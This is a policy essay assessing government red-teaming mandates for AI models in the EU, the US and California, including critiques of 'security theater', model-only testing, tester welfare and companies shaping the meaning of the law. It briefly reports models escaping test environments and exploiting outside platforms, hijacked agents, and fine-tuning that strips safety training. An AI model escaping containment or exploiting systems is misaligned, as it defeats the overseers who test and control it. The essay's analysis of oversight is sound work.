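The British experience also suggests that a government can develop testing methods without requiring companies to test. The UK declined to mandate any set of practices in 2023, but it paid for an institute that has since tested many of the leading models and helped run large competitions. However, companies could choose whether to give the institute access, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

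Industry guides are harder to attribute to the mandates. The Frontier Model Forum's founders announced it in the same month as the White House commitments, and in 2024 it borrowed wording from the executive order. It could have been responding to regulation, trying to shape it, or both. Majumdar and colleagues cite two other guides, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that treats AI red-teaming as part of ordinary software testing, and one from the Cloud Security Alliance on red-teaming AI agents. The second follows a change in products more obviously than a change in law. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun drafting a document on red-teaming, but such standards serve buyers and insurers as well as regulators.

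Paid evaluators also worked before the mandates, but the law is now increasing demand for them. Illinois requires outside evaluation and the Code usually does. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes new state laws on organisations that verify AI safety and on a public registry of AI auditors. The auditor law also calls for standards of independence and integrity. Legislators have again moved before the profession is ready. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

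### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to companies and officials offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. In their view, public discussion of red-teaming does more to "assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to provide a concrete solution.

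Some critics argue that the vague term "red-teaming" can mislead officials. An official who hears that a company red-teamed its model may imagine a systematic test when the company only explored it loosely. If the company doesn't explain what it found or fixed, the exercise can become a stamp of approval. A company's own staff might also never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it.

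Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that red-teaming could not justify confidence in a model's safety even if companies did it well. They compare it with software testing. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million paths (2^20), and each extra branch doubles that number. Testers can try only some of them, so any claim about the rest depends on assumptions about where errors occur. A chatbot that accepts any text poses a similar problem on a much larger scale. Someone who can fine-tune a model may also undo its safety training with fewer than 100 examples. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people came to accept companies' safety claims because of the visible routine of testing and repair, not because the tools could support those claims.

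Neither the AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 required proof that a model was safe, though the paper also says that both demanded safety guarantees. Testing can reduce a risk without eliminating it, just as inspecting a sample of aircraft parts is useful even if some faulty parts get through.

Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can reveal problems that other tests miss. They object to using it as a cure-all, and they want more official guidance. Their criticism doesn't fit some of the testing in 2026 well, because companies and the US government restricted models in response to the results.

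There is good evidence that many red-teaming exercises were too loose to support a broad claim of safety, but much less that officials relaxed because of them. Feffer and colleagues studied tests, papers and public comments, not what regulators believed. Officials may have been too easily reassured in 2023, but this does not seem to have lasted. The AI Office has since judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and California's advisers have asked for stricter rules.

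### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that red-teaming used to mean questioning a whole plan and now mostly means searching for bad outputs. They say a red team should ask what could go wrong at each of seven stages in an AI system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise patients. At inception, the team would ask whether the hospital needs AI for this. During design, it would check whether patients might rely on the chatbot too much, and in the data stage, whether the training records leave out some groups. After launch, it would watch for advice that gets worse as medical practice changes. Even after the hospital retires the chatbot, stored conversations could expose patients' private information. A team that only tries to make the model recommend a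 dangerous dose would miss nearly all of these problems.

The mandates probably didn't start this trend, because DeepMind and Anthropic were already concentrating on harmful text in 2022. Executive Order 14110 defined red-teaming more broadly, as a search for flaws in an AI system, and speakers at NIST's 2024 workshop wanted teams to test whole systems. The AI Act may have reinforced the narrower practice, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing "of the model".

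Testing models separately also has advantages. A developer can do it before anyone knows which products will use the model, and a repair may protect all of them. Majumdar and colleagues' alternative would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can ask how many attacks succeeded against a model but would struggle to judge whether a company had questioned its assumptions thoroughly enough. They acknowledge that their approach needs better tools and much more coordination, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

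Still, the break-ins of summer 2026 support their main point, because testers who examined only the models' answers would have missed the faulty internet connection. The Code does require companies to consider safeguards and realistic tools, so the EU's current rules are somewhat broader than the Act's wording suggests.

### The people who do the testing

Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that policymakers and companies paid attention to the models and neglected the testers. They compare red-teaming with content moderation. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers' instincts about which harmful posts to remove, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Later they outsourced much of the work to people with little job security, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress.

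It is unclear whose values should decide what counts as harm. Early red teams made up their own categories of harm while product teams were still unsure which harms to look for. Staff may know how a model works without knowing much about the languages, laws or communities it affects. Inviting people from those communities can help, but companies may be asking them to relive discrimination for little or no pay.

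The work can also be disturbing in ways that moderation is not. A moderator judges what someone else has written, while a red-teamer may have to imagine being a child abuser or a terrorist and plan what that person would do. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress people can feel after acting against their own ethics. Organisers of the DEF CON contest noted that nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues doubt this shows that nobody was distressed, because people may avoid therapists out of stigma.

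Companies have taken some steps to address these problems. Anthropic consulted specialists on protecting its crowdworkers in 2022, and organisers of other exercises have used content warnings, breaks and the right to opt out. Automated attackers can also reduce people's exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues argue that automation may make the remaining human work easier to overlook. They also say that non-disclosure agreements can stop workers from complaining.

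The essay identifies a gap, but it includes no empirical study of its own and reports finding little research on red-teamers' mental health, so it cannot show how common the harm is or whether mandates made it worse. The risks came with the work and existed before governments got involved. Mandates could plausibly have increased them by creating more demand for testing, especially if smaller companies bought it from the cheapest supplier. The main texts describe the expertise or independence testers should have, but contain little about how employers should treat them.

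Gillespie and colleagues also complain that many red teams worry more about speculative catastrophes than about present harms such as bias. Regulation probably contributed to this, since the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess do not include discrimination. Whether this focus is a distortion depends partly on how serious those four risks are, and one of them, hacking, has become much less speculative since 2024.

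### When companies write the meaning of the law

Edelman's later work describes how a vague law can come to mean whatever organisations already do. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to regulate. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues examined the process in employment law:

1. A law forbids discrimination without specifying how an employer should prevent it.
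2. Employers introduce grievance procedures, evaluations and anti-harassment policies.
3. Managers and lawyers come to treat these as signs that an employer complies.
4. Judges do the same, and tend to infer that an employer with such procedures did not discriminate.

By the last step, an employer can benefit from a complaints office even if the office never helps anyone. The employer need not have planned this, and its managers may sincerely believe that the office works.

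Several parts of AI regulation could lead to the same outcome. The definition of red-teaming in Executive Order 14110 closely followed the one in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report whose lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at OpenAI. The EU Code bases "best practice" on what providers of leading models accept. SB 53 goes further by having each company write the framework that California then holds it to.

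Critics of the Code also say that companies had too much influence over its wording. Euronews (2025) reported on an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Both accounts come from critics, but they agree with each other, and privileged access matters more when the final details are being settled.

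Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's AI code of practice, and about 1,000 people could comment. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive, but that its speed and technical difficulty kept others from taking part fully. Companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, so a code written without their input might have required impossible or useless tests.

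A company could exploit the same vagueness on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) searches the AI Act for loopholes much as a hacker searches software for flaws. It cites an earlier warning that companies might add a token "human in the loop", someone who nominally supervises an AI system, to avoid liability. A token red team could serve the same purpose. Outsiders could struggle to tell such a company from one that sincerely thinks a weak test is enough.

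So far, AI regulation has reached only the early steps of Edelman's process. Companies have created the procedures, and officials have used them as a starting point. There is no well-known ruling in which a court or the AI Office accepted the mere existence of a red team as proof of compliance. The AI Office can ask for random samples of inputs and outputs and run its own tests, which should make such a ruling less likely. It would be a bad sign if its staff, short of time, began checking only for the right documents.

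### The case for flexible rules

Defenders of vague mandates usually answer the critics that nobody knew enough to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation, and recommended policies that would generate evidence for later ones. Ziosi and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A flexible law lets companies try different methods and makes them disclose the results, so that legislators can learn which ones work.

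SB 53 followed this reasoning. In September 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, among other duties, to be able to shut down their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a lighter framework whose requirements companies could fill in as they established best practices.

The threshold of 10^26 training operations, which several states copied from Executive Order 14110, shows the danger of being specific too early, since Mythos apparently fell below it. A detailed test written in 2023 might have become just as outdated. Officials could easily have required experts to type questions into a chat window, which would have revealed little about an agent that can work on a computer for hours.

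But vague rules can become entrenched too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices create lasting habits and institutions, and the broad meaning of "red-teaming" has already spread from one document to the next. A company that builds its compliance department around a loose definition will have reasons to defend it. Flexible rules also produce useful evidence only if people can compare the results, which is still difficult with the system cards of 2026.

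The strongest version of the argument would therefore let companies choose their attacks but standardise what they report. Bommasani and colleagues themselves want policymakers to set clear standards for transparency, and Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to verify what companies claim.

California has already moved on from the lighter approach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) reports that Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". On 18 November 2026, his administration published recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, who had praised the flexibility of the Seoul commitments in 2024, was one of four experts who advised on the recommendations.

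California tightened its approach about a year after passing SB 53, mainly because of incidents, according to the Governor's announcement. The announcement mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms, as well as fears about AI systems that design their own successors. The change could count as a success for flexible rules, but officials seem to have learned at least as much from accidents as from the routine disclosures that the law was meant to produce.

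### Other reasons testing improved

Companies had commercial reasons to red-team before any law required it. Business customers want chatbots that behave predictably and do not invent facts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its customer service chatbot. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the first company to make its models reliably well behaved could capture the market. OpenAI featured red-teaming prominently when it announced its video generator Sora, which suggests that red-teaming also had marketing value.

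Commercial pressure explains some kinds of testing better than others. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them or gives away their data, so it has good reason to test for both. It has less to gain from paying for a long study of biological weapons, since few customers would notice. Mandates are more likely to have mattered for that kind of testing, though fear of a catastrophe and many researchers' own convictions also pushed companies to do it.

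The spread of AI agents also changed the tests. A chatbot's mistake may be limited to the text it writes, but an agent can send an email, run a program or pass bad instructions to another agent. Majumdar and colleagues point out that testers therefore need to examine how agents interact with people, their surroundings and each other. The large competitions on hijacking agents address this problem, and companies would have needed something like them once they sold agents, whatever the law required.

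In 2026, the jump in models' hacking ability affected both mandates and testing methods. Mythos alarmed the White House, which then ordered a new testing process. The summer's break-ins led the AI Office to question companies, prompted calls for embedded evaluators and gave California a reason to reconsider its rules. Mandates and methods grew together that year mostly because both were responses to the same models.

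### Which changes can be credited to the mandates

The mandates sped up the writing of official guidance and compliance documents. The Code appeared 13 months after the EU adopted the AI Act, and China published numerical pass marks less than eight months after regulating generative AI. But a method written quickly is not necessarily good, and NIST's deadline passed without a complete one. The clearest harm is that states copied a training threshold that soon went out of date.

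Mandates plausibly also increased outside testing, drew attention to weapons and loss of control, and gave companies an incentive to describe their tests vaguely. Each effect has a clear mechanism and some supporting examples, but nobody has compared similar companies with and without the legal pressure. Legal endogeneity, in which regulators and courts come to accept companies' own practices as compliance, also remains plausible but unproven until they have decided enough cases to show what they accept.

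Automated attackers, agent competitions and harder hacking tests developed while models, products and laws were all changing, so the improvement in attacks cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The same is true of companies' greater willingness to restrict a model after testing it.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how one developer tests models just above and just below a legal threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations. The models would have similar abilities, and the developer's commercial motives for testing them would be much the same. If the developer spent far more time red-teaming the model above the threshold, the law would be the most likely reason. Developers would have to publish the testing hours, the staff assigned and the access testers had for each model, including models the law does not cover.
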